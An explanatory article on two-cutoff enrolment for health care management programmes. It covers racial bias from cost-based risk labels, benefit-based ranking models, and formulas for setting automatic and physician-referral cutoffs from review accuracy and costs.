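# Two-cutoff enrolment in care management: automatic enrolment, physician referral and model error

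## How the two tiers work

Two-cutoff enrolment is a way for a health system to select patients for a care management programme, which gives extra help to patients with complex health needs. A model assigns each patient a risk score, usually a prediction of next year's health care costs or hospital use. Patients who score above an upper cutoff form the automatic tier, and the health system puts them forward for enrolment without a physician's decision. Patients who score between that cutoff and a lower one form the referral tier, and their primary care physician reviews them and decides whether to refer them. Scores below the lower cutoff lead to no action.

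The best-documented case comes from the United States. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined the risk scores, insurance claims and health records of primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. They looked for racial disparity in the score and found it. They also reported that the health system set the upper cutoff at the 97th percentile and the lower one at the 55th.

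### Why places are scarce

*Managing high-risk patients* (Kodner, 2015) describes a care management programme that Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston began in 2006 for patients on Medicare, the federal insurance for older and disabled people. Each enrolled patient had a nurse case manager who worked inside the primary care practice. In the first three months the nurse fully assessed the patient's needs, then drew up a care plan with the physician. After that the nurse explained medicines, followed up missed appointments, arranged transport and received an alert by email and pager whenever the patient went to the emergency department. A pharmacist looked for drugs that a patient could stop taking, and a mental health team handled psychiatric and substance abuse problems.

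Twelve case managers worked with 190 physicians. Each case manager carried about 180 to 220 patients, so the programme had room for about 2,160 to 2,640 patients in practices that had 15,230 on Medicare. The only way to add places is to hire more case managers or have each one spend less time per patient. In *Tacking Upwind*, Benson, Price and colleagues (2023) studied the same programme after the health system had opened it to commercially insured adults under 65. They list the care managers' limited capacity among the reasons an eligible patient might not be enrolled automatically.

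With places this scarce, a health system would ideally give them to the patients with the largest expected benefit, meaning those whose outcomes the programme would change most. Expected benefit differs from risk. A patient close to death may have very high predicted costs that a care manager can do little to reduce, while someone at moderate risk who keeps missing dialysis may gain a great deal. Benefit is hard to estimate because it requires comparing what happens to a patient with the programme to what would have happened without it. Obermeyer and colleagues explain that health systems therefore assume that patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, which allows them to rank patients using ordinary prediction.

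### From insurance claims to a percentile

The raw material is insurance claims, the bills that hospitals, physicians and pharmacies send to an insurer. They carry codes for diagnoses, procedures and drugs. Hileman, Mehmud and Rosenberg (2016), in *Risk Scoring in Health Insurance*, set out how such records become a score. The modeller first sorts thousands of diagnosis codes into broader conditions such as diabetes or heart disease. A regression on past patients then attaches a weight to each condition, and to age and sex, according to how much each adds to spending. In its simplest form the score is a sum:

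score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₚxₚ

Each x records a fact about the patient (for example, 1 if diabetes appears in the claims and 0 if it does not), and each b is the weight of that fact. Modellers usually divide spending by its average first, so that a score of 1.0 means average cost. As an invented example, suppose being a 60-year-old woman adds 0.3, diabetes adds 0.8 and heart failure adds 1.5. A 60-year-old woman with both conditions scores 2.6, so her predicted cost is 2.6 times the average.

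A model's label is the outcome it is trained to predict. For enrolment the label has to lie in the future, so health systems use what actuaries call a prospective model. *Accuracy of Claims-Based Risk Scoring Models* (Hileman and Steele, 2016) defines this as a model that uses information from one year to predict spending in the next. The commercial algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues examined is of this type. Its inputs are a year of claims data: age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs, but not race. Its label is the patient's total medical expenditure in the following year.

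The last step is to rank the scores. A percentile cutoff selects a fixed share of patients whatever their absolute risk, so a cutoff at the 97th percentile selects the top 3% of any population, healthy or sick. Ranks also don't show how unevenly costs are spread. At this hospital, patients with the median score went on to cost about $5,000 in the year, and patients in the top 5% about $35,000. The referral tier starts at the 55th percentile, close to the median, so its patients range from those with ordinary costs to those nearly as expensive as patients in the automatic tier.

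### The documented design

Obermeyer and colleagues describe the top group as "automatically identified for enrollment" and label it "Defaulted into program" on their graphs. For patients above the 55th percentile, the primary care physician receives contextual data from the health record and claims, and is asked to consider whether the patient would benefit from the programme. The physician therefore judges benefit, while the model's score ranks patients by predicted cost.

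Taken literally, that request covers everyone above the 55th percentile, including the top 3%. A summary by Chicago Booth, the business school of one of the study's authors, limits the physician's part to the 55th to 96th percentiles, and the counts below follow that reading. They are calculated from the percentiles and scaled to 100,000 patient-years (one patient-year is one patient observed for one calendar year; the study had 100,009). They assume that the percentiles refer to the study's own sample, which is consistent with the average percentiles of 50 for White patients and 52 for Black patients. If the health system ranked a wider population, the counts would shift somewhat.

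| Tier | Percentile of risk score | Patient-years | What follows from the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Above the 97th | 3,000 | The health system identifies the patient for enrolment |
| Referral | 55th to 97th | 42,000 | The physician receives data and considers enrolment |
| Neither | Below the 55th | 55,000 | No action |

The referral tier has 14 patient-years for every one in the automatic tier. Enrolled patients made up only 1.3% of observations, about 1,300. That would be 43% of the automatic tier if they had all come from it, or about 3% of the referral tier if they had all come from there. So more than half of the patient-years that the health system "automatically identified" were not recorded as enrolled, and neither were at least 97% of those in the referral tier.

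The share of the automatic tier that enrolled is probably well under 43%. Enrolled patients accounted for 2.9% of all costs, which makes them a little over twice as expensive as the average patient. Patients in the top 5% of scores cost about four and a half times the average. If enrolled patients came mainly from the automatic tier, their costs should be closer to those of the top 5%, unless the patients who enrolled from that tier had unusually low costs. A good part of the enrolment therefore probably came from physicians' referrals.

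"Automatic" here describes only how patients are identified, and an identified patient may still not enrol. Obermeyer and colleagues name some administrative conditions: the patient's practice had to take part, the patient had to live outside a nursing home, and insurance coverage had to be continuous. Patients can also refuse. Enrolment was voluntary in the Boston programme that Kodner describes, and patients were confused and suspicious when an outside company made the first calls. The case managers took over the calls after two months, and 88% of the original pool eventually enrolled. The enrolment rate therefore depends on how the health system approaches patients and on how many places it has.

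Programs can also use scores and clinicians in other ways. One is to select patients by score alone. At UCLA, an AI tool selects around 250 of some 480,000 primary care patients each month, and nurses call to enrol them. Another is to rely on physicians alone, who refer whomever they think suitable without starting from a list. In a third, a model proposes a list, and physicians and nurses decide on every name. *Implementing a Hybrid Approach to Select Patients for Care Management* (2016) describes this method at Partners Healthcare in Massachusetts. The two-cutoff design selects patients at the top of the ranking by score alone and has clinicians decide on each patient in the middle.

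### Which errors a referral tier might absorb

Obermeyer and colleagues call the score a "screening tool", which serves in part to alert physicians to high-risk patients, but in the main text they give no reason for choosing 55 or 97 as the cutoffs. The referral tier can be interpreted as a buffer, where a human reviews patients for whom the model's predictions are less certain, but the health system may have had other motives. *Implementing a Hybrid Approach* mentions that physicians who take part in selection may support the programme more readily, and that alone could justify a referral tier even if the model made no mistakes.

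The referral tier can correct an error only if the patient falls between the two cutoffs and the physician judges well. Judging well means referring a large share of the patients who would benefit and a small share of those who would not. These two shares together make up review accuracy. Four kinds of error meet these conditions to very different degrees.

Random error is the gap between a prediction and what happens to one particular patient. A score is an average over people with the same recorded profile, and individuals scatter widely around it. The US Society of Actuaries compared commercial models in 2007 and found that most of the variation in people's spending the following year remained unexplained. There is therefore no real difference between a patient at percentile 96.8 and one at 97.2. With a single cutoff at 97, the first would get nothing, but with a referral tier, a physician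 at least considers the case. The design handles random error better than it handles other kinds of error. It still does nothing for a patient at 54.8, just below the lower cutoff, though that patient probably had less to gain. It also automatically enrols patients whose scores are above the upper cutoff only by chance.

A second source of error is missing information. Claims don't show whether a patient lives alone, understands the prescriptions or can pay for them. They also arrive late, and in the United States they may lack records of substance use or HIV, which insurers remove before passing the data on. A physician who has known the patient for years can fill many of these gaps, but is consulted only if the model places the patient above the 55th percentile. A patient who belongs at the 90th percentile will therefore still reach a physician if the model places them at the 60th, but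 not if it places them at the 50th.

A wrong label is harder to deal with, because the model can accurately predict an outcome that is the wrong basis for ranking patients. Label-choice bias arises when the predicted outcome is a poor proxy for the one that matters, and a worse proxy for some groups than for others. The algorithm in the 2019 study predicted cost, and its predictions were well calibrated by race, meaning that Black and White patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs. But Obermeyer and colleagues found that the Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. This kind of error shifts a whole group down the ranking. Some of its members drop from the automatic tier into the referral tier, where a physician may still refer them, and others drop out of the referral tier altogether. Physicians who see one patient at a time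 can't see the pattern, and at this hospital they corrected only a small part of the error.

Finally, the data can be faulty. A physician who orders a test to exclude heart failure may enter the code for heart failure on the claim, and a poorly designed model will count the disease as present. Hileman and colleagues note that physicians also prescribe nadolol, a drug for high blood pressure, for migraine, which can make a migraine patient look like a heart patient. Someone who joined the insurer in October may appear healthy only because they have just three months of claims. Lists also go out of date. *Implementing a Hybrid Approach* records 5,046 patients at Partners in 2013 whom the algorithm had flagged but physicians had not reviewed the year before. Of these, 1,267, a quarter, came off the list because they had died, moved, gone into long-term care, changed insurance or had no primary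 care clinician in the system.

A physician will notice most such faults at once, such as a heart disease code on the record of the migraine patient. But a fault that raises a score may move the patient into the automatic tier, where, on the narrower reading of the design, no physician checks the record before the health system puts the patient forward. One that lowers a score may drop the patient below the 55th percentile, the cutoff for physician referral. A fault that affects many patients at once, such as a missing feed of pharmacy claims, would not change the size of the tiers, because the percentile cutoffs select 3% and 42% of the list however bad the scores are.

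## Choosing what the score predicts

The label determines the order in which a model ranks patients, and a cutoff then sets how far down that list a health system goes. Suppose patient A has five chronic conditions, rarely sees a doctor and will cost $8,000 next year, while patient B has three conditions and will cost $12,000. A model that predicts cost well ranks B above A, so B meets any cutoff that A meets. A health system could set a lower cutoff for a group whose needs the score underrates, but patients within each group would still be ranked by cost. The health system therefore has to choose the label before it sets the cutoffs.

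### Equal costs, unequal illness

The best evidence on how much the label matters comes from the hospital with the 97th and 55th percentile cutoffs. Obermeyer and colleagues had the algorithm's scores and inputs and knew which outcome it predicted, which is rare for outside researchers studying a commercial product. Their sample had 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, grouped by the race they reported to the hospital. All were insured, 71% commercially and the rest through Medicare. The researchers compared each score with the patient's later costs and sickness. Their main measure of sickness was the number of active chronic conditions in the health record.

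They tested whether the score was calibrated by race, for health as well as for cost. With R for the score, Y for the outcome and E for the average within a group, this requires

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

Black and White patients with the same score had nearly the same average costs, but Black patients were in worse health. At the median score, costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. At the 97th percentile, where automatic identification begins, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8.

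A count of diagnoses includes only the conditions that clinicians have found. Patients who get less care may have unrecorded illnesses, so the count could understate the gap. Measurements of severity also show a gap in the same direction. At equal scores, Black patients' systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher.

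The score can predict cost accurately and still be a poor measure of health because the hospital's Black patients generated less spending than equally ill White patients. They cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less than those with the same specific conditions. They had less inpatient surgery and fewer specialist visits, but more emergency care and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes, including transport, inflexible jobs, distrust of the health system and the way physicians treat Black patients. Whatever the causes, a model that predicts cost accurately will reproduce the gap. More data or a better algorithm wouldn't help, since either would only make the cost predictions more accurate.

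### What the simulation and the retraining each measure

The study's best-known result is that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients above the 97th percentile from 17.7% to 46.5%. The abstract describes these patients as "receiving additional help", but many of them never enrolled. The 46.5% also comes from a simulation, not from a model. The researchers repeatedly swapped a White patient above the cutoff for a Black patient below it who had more chronic conditions, until the Black and White patients at the margin were equally sick.

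A real score is unlikely to reach 46.5%, because the swaps rely on the conditions patients turned out to have, which are not known when a score is calculated. The swaps also run in only one direction, so a very sick White patient below the cutoff never replaces a healthier patient. The simulation is more useful as a measure of the disparity's size. The same procedure raised the Black share at every cutoff above the 50th percentile, so moving either of the hospital's cutoffs within that range would have left the bias in place.

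To find out what a different label would do, the researchers trained three new models on two thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The models used the same kind of inputs, again without race, and differed only in the label. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

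| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients in a group of the same size, from 14.1% to 26.7%. But the group chosen with the new label accounted for 12.1% of all spending instead of 16.5%, which matters to a health system that runs the programme partly to save money. The 17.7% in the simulation is the wrong baseline for measuring the label's effect because it comes from the commercial algorithm, which its developer trained on national data.

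Avoidable cost is a reasonable compromise because care management works mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital, and it tends to increase spending on primary care and help at home. A total-cost label therefore includes a lot of spending that the programme was never going to reduce. The patients selected by the avoidable-cost model accounted for more of the avoidable spending than those selected by either of the other models, and for more illness than those selected by the total-cost model. The health system has to decide what the programme is for and pick the label closest to that purpose, rather than choose a label by the share of Black patients it selects.

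### Changes to products on the market

Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients nationally. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then kept the model's inputs and training process but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. The change was experimental, and the researchers hoped that the improvements would reach a later version of the product.

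There appears to be no public confirmation that they did. The manufacturer was Optum, part of the insurer UnitedHealth Group, and the product was Impact Pro. According to a 2019 news report archived in the AI Incident Database, Optum called the researchers' conclusion "misleading" and argued that health systems should use the cost model alongside other information, "including, most importantly, the doctor's expertise". That defence depends on physicians correcting the ranking, and at the hospital in the study they corrected little of it. Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm* reports that New York's insurance and health regulators also wrote to the company, asking it to show that the algorithm did not discriminate or else stop using it.

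More than four years later, Obermeyer (2024) stated in written testimony to the US Senate, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, that many of the biased algorithms "remain in use today". In the official record of the hearing, the Senate Finance Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Health Care* (2026), the chairman repeats Obermeyer's estimate that algorithmic bias still affected 100 million patients. This is a rough figure for algorithmic bias in general, not a count of Impact Pro's users.

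Obermeyer also told the senators that many developers say their models predict "health risks" or "health needs" when the models predict cost. A buyer therefore has to ask exactly which variable the model predicts. The buyer can then compare scores with later health, overall and by group, without access to the model's inner workings.

### Ranking by expected benefit

A label based on health still ranks patients by need. A benefit model instead tries to estimate how much each patient would gain from the programme:

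benefit(x) = E[Y | x, no programme] − E[Y | x, programme]

Here x is what the health system knows about the patient, and Y is an outcome it wants to reduce, such as spending or hospital visits. The data show each patient's outcome either with the programme or without it, but not both. The model has to estimate the missing outcome from similar patients, which requires records of patients who went through the programme and of comparable patients who did not.

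North Carolina's Medicaid programme, the public insurance for people on low incomes, offers the simplest example. The organisation that ran its care management could support fewer than 1% of members at a time. DuBard and Jackson (2018), in *Active Redesign of a Medicaid Care Management Strategy*, describe how it built what it called an impactability score:

1. The analysts took 14,839 patients who had not received care management and fitted a regression that predicted their spending over six months from their earlier records.
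2. They applied this regression to 23,455 patients who had received care management, which gave each one an expected spending without the programme.
3. They subtracted actual spending from expected spending to estimate what the programme had saved on each patient.
4. They fitted another regression to predict that saving from the patient's earlier records. Its output, in dollars per month, is the score.

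The organisation gave priority to patients who scored above 200, meaning an expected saving of $1,200 over six months. Of 1.75 million members, 12,877 (0.7%) scored at least 200. Many very sick patients scored lower. Only 11% of a group on dialysis with diabetes reached 200, and 15% of a group with heart failure, chronic lung disease and another serious condition. Missed prescriptions, emergency visits and spending that the patient's illnesses did not explain were better predictors of savings than any diagnosis.

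DuBard and Jackson then compared ways of choosing 5,000 patients. Care management saved an estimated $5,922 per patient over six months among those with the highest impactability scores, and $1,650 among those with the highest scores on a standard Medicare risk measure. This gap is probably too large, because they tested the impactability score on the same patients whose savings they had used to build it, which gives it an advantage it would not have with new patients. Both also worked for the organisation, and patients had not been assigned to care management at random.

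A Wisconsin health system tried its score on new patients. *Impactability Modeling for Reducing Medicare Accountable Care Organization Payments and Hospital Events* (Smith, Yu and colleagues, 2022) studied a Medicare accountable care organisation, a group of providers responsible for the cost and quality of its patients' care. From 2013 its programme considered patients whose risk of hospital admission or death within six months was above 13%, and those whom physicians referred. In 2017 it added a benefit score, which classed patients as high benefit if it predicted that the programme would reduce their Medicare payments by more than about $1,200 in a year. Both scores used absolute cutoffs rather than percentiles.

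In the original programme, high-benefit patients had 117 fewer unplanned hospital events per 100 patients over a year than matched patients outside it, and their Medicare payments were about $11,500 lower per person. Patients with a low score or no score showed no clear gain. But data from most of these patients had also been used to build the score. The researchers corrected for this and found that it made no difference, though new patients would provide a better test.

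That test came in 2018, when the health system opened a new programme with clinic-based nurses and about one contact a month instead of three. The score still worked to some extent among high-risk patients. Those with high predicted benefit had 65 fewer events per 100 patients (confidence interval 1 to 128), but no clear reduction in payments. The score failed among patients below the 13% risk level, where those with high predicted benefit had 72 more events per 100 than their matches, a difference just short of statistical significance. A benefit score that a health system has developed on its sickest patients may therefore be useless for ranking the moderate-risk patients who make up most of the referral tier in a two-cutoff design.

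### A direct comparison in 2026

The most recent study, *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* (Sheth, Anders and colleagues, 2026), compared ranking patients by risk with ranking them by expected benefit. It followed 9,266 Medicaid patients at clinics in Washington State, all in the top 30% for predicted risk of an emergency visit or hospital stay. From May to August 2024, every clinic's care team contacted patients in order of risk. In September, one group of clinics switched to ordering high-risk patients by expected benefit. The care teams received a ranked list each month and did not know which method had produced it.

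The benefit model was a causal forest, which grows many decision trees. An ordinary decision tree splits patients into groups with different outcomes, but a causal forest looks for splits where the difference in outcomes between treated and untreated patients changes from one group to the next. When the researchers ranked the same patients by risk and by benefit, only 20.4% of the top third overlapped. Ranking by risk favoured people with several long-standing illnesses and frequent hospital use, while ranking by benefit favoured people with newer diagnoses who were missing medication, had been refused a prescription by their insurer or had recently lost a reliable source of food.

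Clinics that switched had 92.4 fewer emergency visits and hospital stays per 1,000 member-months than the expected 187.5 (one member-month is one person enrolled for one month). If reordering the list caused this, it cut acute care roughly in half, which is hard to believe. Only 31% of patients had any contact with a care manager. The estimated reduction for them was 208.4 per 1,000 member-months, which would account for about 64 of the 92.4 (31% of 208.4). The remaining 28 or so would have to come from patients the programme never reached, or from something else that changed at those clinics. The researchers found no similar drop among patients below the top 30%, which counts against a change affecting everyone at the clinics.

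There are other reasons for caution. The health system and its partner chose which clinics would switch, partly according to how ready they were. The researchers calculated that an unmeasured factor could explain away the result if it was associated with both the switch and the outcome by a ratio of 1.5. All but one of the authors work for Waymark, the company that provided the care management and could profit from the algorithm. The study is good evidence that patients chosen by risk differ from those chosen by benefit, but weaker evidence of how much a health system would gain by switching.

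### Whether benefit scores favour patients who are easier to help

One practical objection to benefit models is that they are harder to check than risk models. A health system can compare a risk score's predictions with outcomes after a year, but it never observes an individual patient's benefit. Benefit models also have far less data to learn from. The Wisconsin score came from 339 enrolled patients, while a commercial risk model can learn from millions. A benefit score is also specific to a particular programme, so a new kind of nurse visit may make it obsolete.

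The other objection is that predicting response could be unfair. People who answer the phone, keep appointments and have a stable home may respond better to a care manager, so a model that predicts response could rank them above people in more difficult circumstances. Missed appointments and use of the online patient portal were among the main predictors in Wisconsin. Similarly, *Accountability for reasonableness and criteria for admission, triage and discharge* warns that selecting intensive care patients by expected benefit can deepen existing disadvantage. Patients with poor access to care arrive sicker, have less chance of recovery and may lose the bed for that reason.

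Label-choice bias can also affect scores that predict benefit. The North Carolina and Wisconsin scores both measured benefit in dollars saved. If one group generates less spending than another that is equally ill, there is less spending to reduce, and the score may underrate how much the group's health would improve. Counting hospital and emergency visits, as in Washington, avoids putting a price on care but still misses people who don't go to hospital when they are ill.

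The patients these models select do not look like easy cases. Care managers in North Carolina interviewed 18,439 patients with high impactability scores and found that 78% had at least one serious social difficulty, such as mental illness, unstable housing or no transport. African American members made up 38% of those with high scores and 37% of those with low ones, although this doesn't compare people who were equally ill. In Washington, care teams reached and engaged similar shares of patients under both rankings, so the benefit model was not just choosing people who were easier to contact. Sheth and colleagues found no significant difference in effect by race. They estimated 65 fewer visits for Black patients and 106 fewer for White patients, but the confidence intervals were wide enough that a real difference could have gone undetected.

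This answers the objection that benefit models pick people who are easy to reach. Neither this nor better estimates can settle whether a place should go to the person who would gain most or to the person in greatest need. The Washington clinics used both criteria, with risk deciding who was eligible and expected benefit deciding whom to call first. A health system with no record of past enrolment cannot build a benefit model, so it has to rank by need. The 2019 results give it good reason to predict avoidable cost or health instead of total cost.

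## Calculating the two cutoffs from costs and review accuracy

After ranking its patients, a health system still has to set the cutoffs. For each patient, it can do nothing, ask a physician to review the case, or enrol the patient directly. The best choice depends on how likely the patient is to benefit, what good and bad enrolments are worth, and how accurately physicians judge cases. If the health system can quantify each of these, it can calculate both cutoffs.

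### Comparing the three actions

The calculation uses six quantities:

- p is the probability that the patient would benefit from the programme.
- B is the net gain from enrolling someone who benefits.
- H is the loss from enrolling someone who does not.
- r is the cost of one physician review.
- s is the share of benefiting patients whom the reviewer refers.
- f is the share of non-benefiting patients whom the reviewer also refers.

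Direct enrolment gains B with probability p and loses H with probability 1 − p. A review always costs r. It gains B only if the patient would benefit and the physician refers them, and it loses H only if the patient would not benefit and the physician refers them anyway. Assuming that everyone put forward then enrols, the average values are:

nothing = 0

review = psB − (1 − p)fH − r

direct enrolment = pB − (1 − p)H

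Suppose B is $3,000, H is $1,000 and r is $50, and a good reviewer refers 80% of the patients who would benefit and 30% of those who would not. These figures are all invented. Without reviewers, the health system would enrol anyone for whom pB is larger than (1 − p)H, which means anyone with p above H/(B + H), or 0.25. With the good reviewer, the three actions compare as follows.

| Probability of benefit | Nothing | Review | Direct enrolment |
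|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $0 | −$80 | −$600 |
| 0.3 | $0 | $460 | $200 |
| 0.6 | $0 | $1,270 | $1,400 |

Review is the best action only for the patient whose probability of benefit is 0.3. Enrolment is worthwhile when that probability is above 25%. Among patients like this one, 53% of those the physician refers would benefit, compared with 11% of those the physician turns down, so the physician's decision determines whether to enrol the patient. At 0.1, only 23% of referred patients would benefit, so even a referral would not justify enrolment. At 0.6, 30% of the patients the physician turns down would still benefit, so the health system should enrol them whatever the physician decides.

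The lower cutoff is the probability at which a review is worth exactly as much as doing nothing:

psB − (1 − p)fH − r = 0

p(sB + fH) = fH + r

lower cutoff = (fH + r) / (sB + fH)

The upper cutoff is the probability at which direct enrolment is worth as much as a review:

pB − (1 − p)H = psB − (1 − p)fH − r

p(1 − s)B = (1 − p)(1 − f)H − r

upper cutoff = ((1 − f)H − r) / ((1 − s)B + (1 − f)H)

In the middle line of the second calculation, the left side is the loss from turning away people at review who would benefit. The right side is the saving from turning away people who would not benefit, minus the cost of the review. Above the upper cutoff, the loss is larger than this net saving.

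### How reviewer accuracy sets the width of the referral tier

The next table changes the reviewer and keeps B, H and r the same. The last column gives the most a review can add for any patient, compared with the better of the other two actions.

| Reviewer | s | f | Lower cutoff | Upper cutoff | Most a review adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.02 | 0.95 | $700 |
| Good | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.13 | 0.50 | $325 |
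| Weak | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.26 | $25 |
| Rarely refers | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.25 | $10 |

The right width for the referral tier depends on how much information the physician's review adds to the model's score, so a health system can't calculate it from the model alone. Nearly every patient should be referred if the reviewer is perfect. If the reviewer is weak, the tier shrinks to almost nothing, and the health system might as well use a single cutoff at 0.25.

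A review adds most for a patient at 0.25, where the health system would otherwise be indifferent between enrolling the patient and doing nothing. There it adds

(s − f) × BH/(B + H) − r

Böttcher and Felder (2025) derive an equivalent peak for medical tests in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*. A referral tier is worth having only if the peak is positive. In the example, BH/(B + H) is $750, so s must exceed f by at least 0.067. A physician who refers the same share of both kinds of patient adds nothing, however many patients they refer.

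If reviews were free, the lower cutoff would depend on the reviewer's accuracy only through s/f, and the upper cutoff only through (1 − s)/(1 − f). Statisticians call these the positive and negative likelihood ratios, and *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* uses them to split a single treatment threshold into two. If the physician seldom refers the wrong patients, it becomes worthwhile to review people further down the ranking. Reviewing people near the top, instead of enrolling them directly, is safer when the physician seldom overlooks patients who should be enrolled.

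The reviewer who rarely refers anyone is five times as likely to refer a patient who would benefit as one who would not, a better ratio than the good reviewer's. With this reviewer, the lower cutoff would be 0.06 if reviews cost nothing. At $50 per review it rises to 0.22, because the health system pays for many reviews that lead to no enrolment. The hospital with the 55th and 97th percentile cutoffs may have had this problem, since few patients in its referral tier enrolled, but low enrolment does not prove that physicians rarely referred them.

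### Origins in medical testing and pattern recognition

The reasoning comes from clinical medicine, where a physician who suspects a disease can withhold treatment, order a test or treat without testing. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived two probabilities of disease that separate these choices. The physician should withhold treatment below the "testing" threshold, test only between the two thresholds, and treat without testing above the "test-treatment" threshold.

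Care management fits the same structure, with the physician's review in place of the test and enrolment in place of treatment. Here s corresponds to the test's sensitivity, the share of sick people who test positive, and f to one minus its specificity, the share of healthy people who test positive. With those substitutions, the formulas that Böttcher and Felder credit to Pauker and Kassirer are identical to the two above. Kohn (2009), in *Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds*, derives the same formulas by counting a missed benefit as a loss instead of counting a successful treatment as a gain. The cutoffs are the same because they depend only on the differences between the actions.

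In an example from a National Academies Press publication, a patient's probability of disease is 0.98 after an abnormal exercise test and still 0.76 after a normal one. If the physician would treat anyone with a probability above, say, 0.5, the test is not worth doing because neither result changes the treatment. By the same argument, the automatic tier should contain the patients whom the health system would want to enrol even if their physician advised against it.

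Engineers who built machines to recognise patterns, such as printed characters, faced a similar choice. A machine that must classify every item will make mistakes on the hardest ones, so it may be better to reject those and leave them to a person. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the best rule for deciding which items to reject. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) gives the rule for a yes-or-no decision. If a mistake costs 1 and a rejection costs c, which is less than 0.5, the machine should classify an item as yes when p is above 1 − c, classify it as no when p is below c, and otherwise reject it. With c at 0.2, it rejects every item with p between 0.2 and 0.8.

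The two cutoff formulas reduce to Chow's rule when the reviewer never errs and both kinds of mistake cost the same. With a perfect reviewer, the cutoffs are r/B and 1 − r/H, and setting B and H to 1 and r to c gives c and 1 − c. The model's uncertainty about a patient is a sufficient reason for referral only if the reviewer is reliable, though people often justify referral tiers by that uncertainty. In the example, directly enrolling a patient at 0.4 is worth $600 on average, and getting a weak reviewer's opinion first would reduce that to $310. The tier forms around the break-even probability, which need not be 0.5, where a yes-or-no prediction is least certain. Here it is 0.25, because missing someone who would benefit costs three times as much as wasting a place.

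### Where the values of B and H come from

Care management programmes rarely publish figures for B and H, but a health system can build them from simpler ones. Luo, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *Using Computational Approaches to Improve Risk-Stratified Patient Management*, observe that health systems set their risk thresholds by rule of thumb, and they propose a calculation to replace it. For each percentile of risk, it estimates how enrolment would change a patient's future costs:

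change in cost = programme cost − (events per patient × share avoided × cost per event)

An event is something the programme tries to prevent, such as a hospital admission. The health system estimates the number of events per patient by running the model on old data and counting the events among patients in each percentile. It takes the cost of an event from its own records. The programme's cost and the share of events it prevents come from published studies or, if there are none, from a clinician's rough estimate. The calculation then starts at the highest percentile and works down, assigning each one to the cheapest option that still has room.

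Suppose a programme costs $5,000 per patient and prevents 30% of hospital admissions, each costing $20,000. In a percentile where patients average 1.5 admissions a year, enrolment saves $9,000 per patient, or $4,000 after the programme's cost. Where they average 0.4, it saves $2,400, a net loss of $2,600. The programme breaks even at 0.83 admissions per patient per year. The programme cost and the 30% are within the ranges that Luo and colleagues quote, though they give 30% to 40% as the most that good programmes achieve. Their paper is a study plan, so it reports no calculated thresholds. They planned to test how much the results changed when the uncertain inputs varied, which is sensible with numbers this rough.

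These inputs also give B and H. H is the cost of the programme, which is wasted on a patient who does not benefit. B is the savings from a patient who does benefit, minus that cost. In the earlier example, the programme costs $1,000 and saves $4,000 for each patient who benefits, so H is $1,000 and B is $3,000. The calculation by Luo and colleagues then breaks even at 0.25, the same as the single cutoff. They expected clinicians to make the final decisions, but their formula has no terms for the cost or accuracy of a clinician's review, and adding these produces two cutoffs instead of one.

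A calculation that counts only money repeats the bias of the cost label. Suppose patients in one group gain as much health from the programme as everyone else, but because they receive less care, each one who benefits saves $2,500 instead of $4,000. Their break-even probability would be 0.40 instead of 0.25, so the health system would turn away patients it would have enrolled if they had been in another group. Böttcher and Felder avoid this by giving health a monetary value. They multiply the quality-adjusted life years a patient gains (years of life weighted by the patient's health) by what society would pay for one, then subtract the cost of treatment. At $100,000 per year of full health, a gain of 0.04, about two weeks, is worth $4,000. After subtracting a programme cost of $1,000, B is again $3,000 for both groups.

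H can include the patient's time and unnecessary appointments as well as the programme's cost. When places are limited, H must also include the benefit the next patient in line would have gained, which can raise both cutoffs considerably.

### From a probability to a percentile

The formulas produce probabilities, but health systems usually set cutoffs by rank. A calibration curve can convert one to the other. To draw it, the analyst sorts past patients by score, divides them into narrow bands, calculates the outcome rate in each band and fits a smooth line through the results. The percentile cutoff is the percentile at which the line crosses the calculated probability.

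The curve has to show the probability of benefit, but a calibration curve normally shows the probability of an event. If half the patients in a band are admitted to hospital and the programme prevents a fifth of those admissions, the probability of benefit is about 0.10, not 0.50. With the good reviewer, confusing the two would put patients in the automatic tier for whom the best action is to do nothing. Risk can also be counted twice. *The threshold model revisited* distinguishes decisions in which probabilities and values are independent from those in which they are not. If p already reflects how likely a patient is to be admitted, B has to be the value of an avoided admission, not adjusted again for how likely the admission was.

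Multiplying risk by a fixed share of events avoided assumes that the programme works equally well at every level of risk. The low predicted savings for many of the sickest patients in North Carolina give reason to doubt this. A health system that has records of enrolled and comparable unenrolled patients would do better to estimate the benefit separately for each risk band.

The curve below is invented so that the good reviewer's cutoffs fall on the 55th and 97th percentiles.

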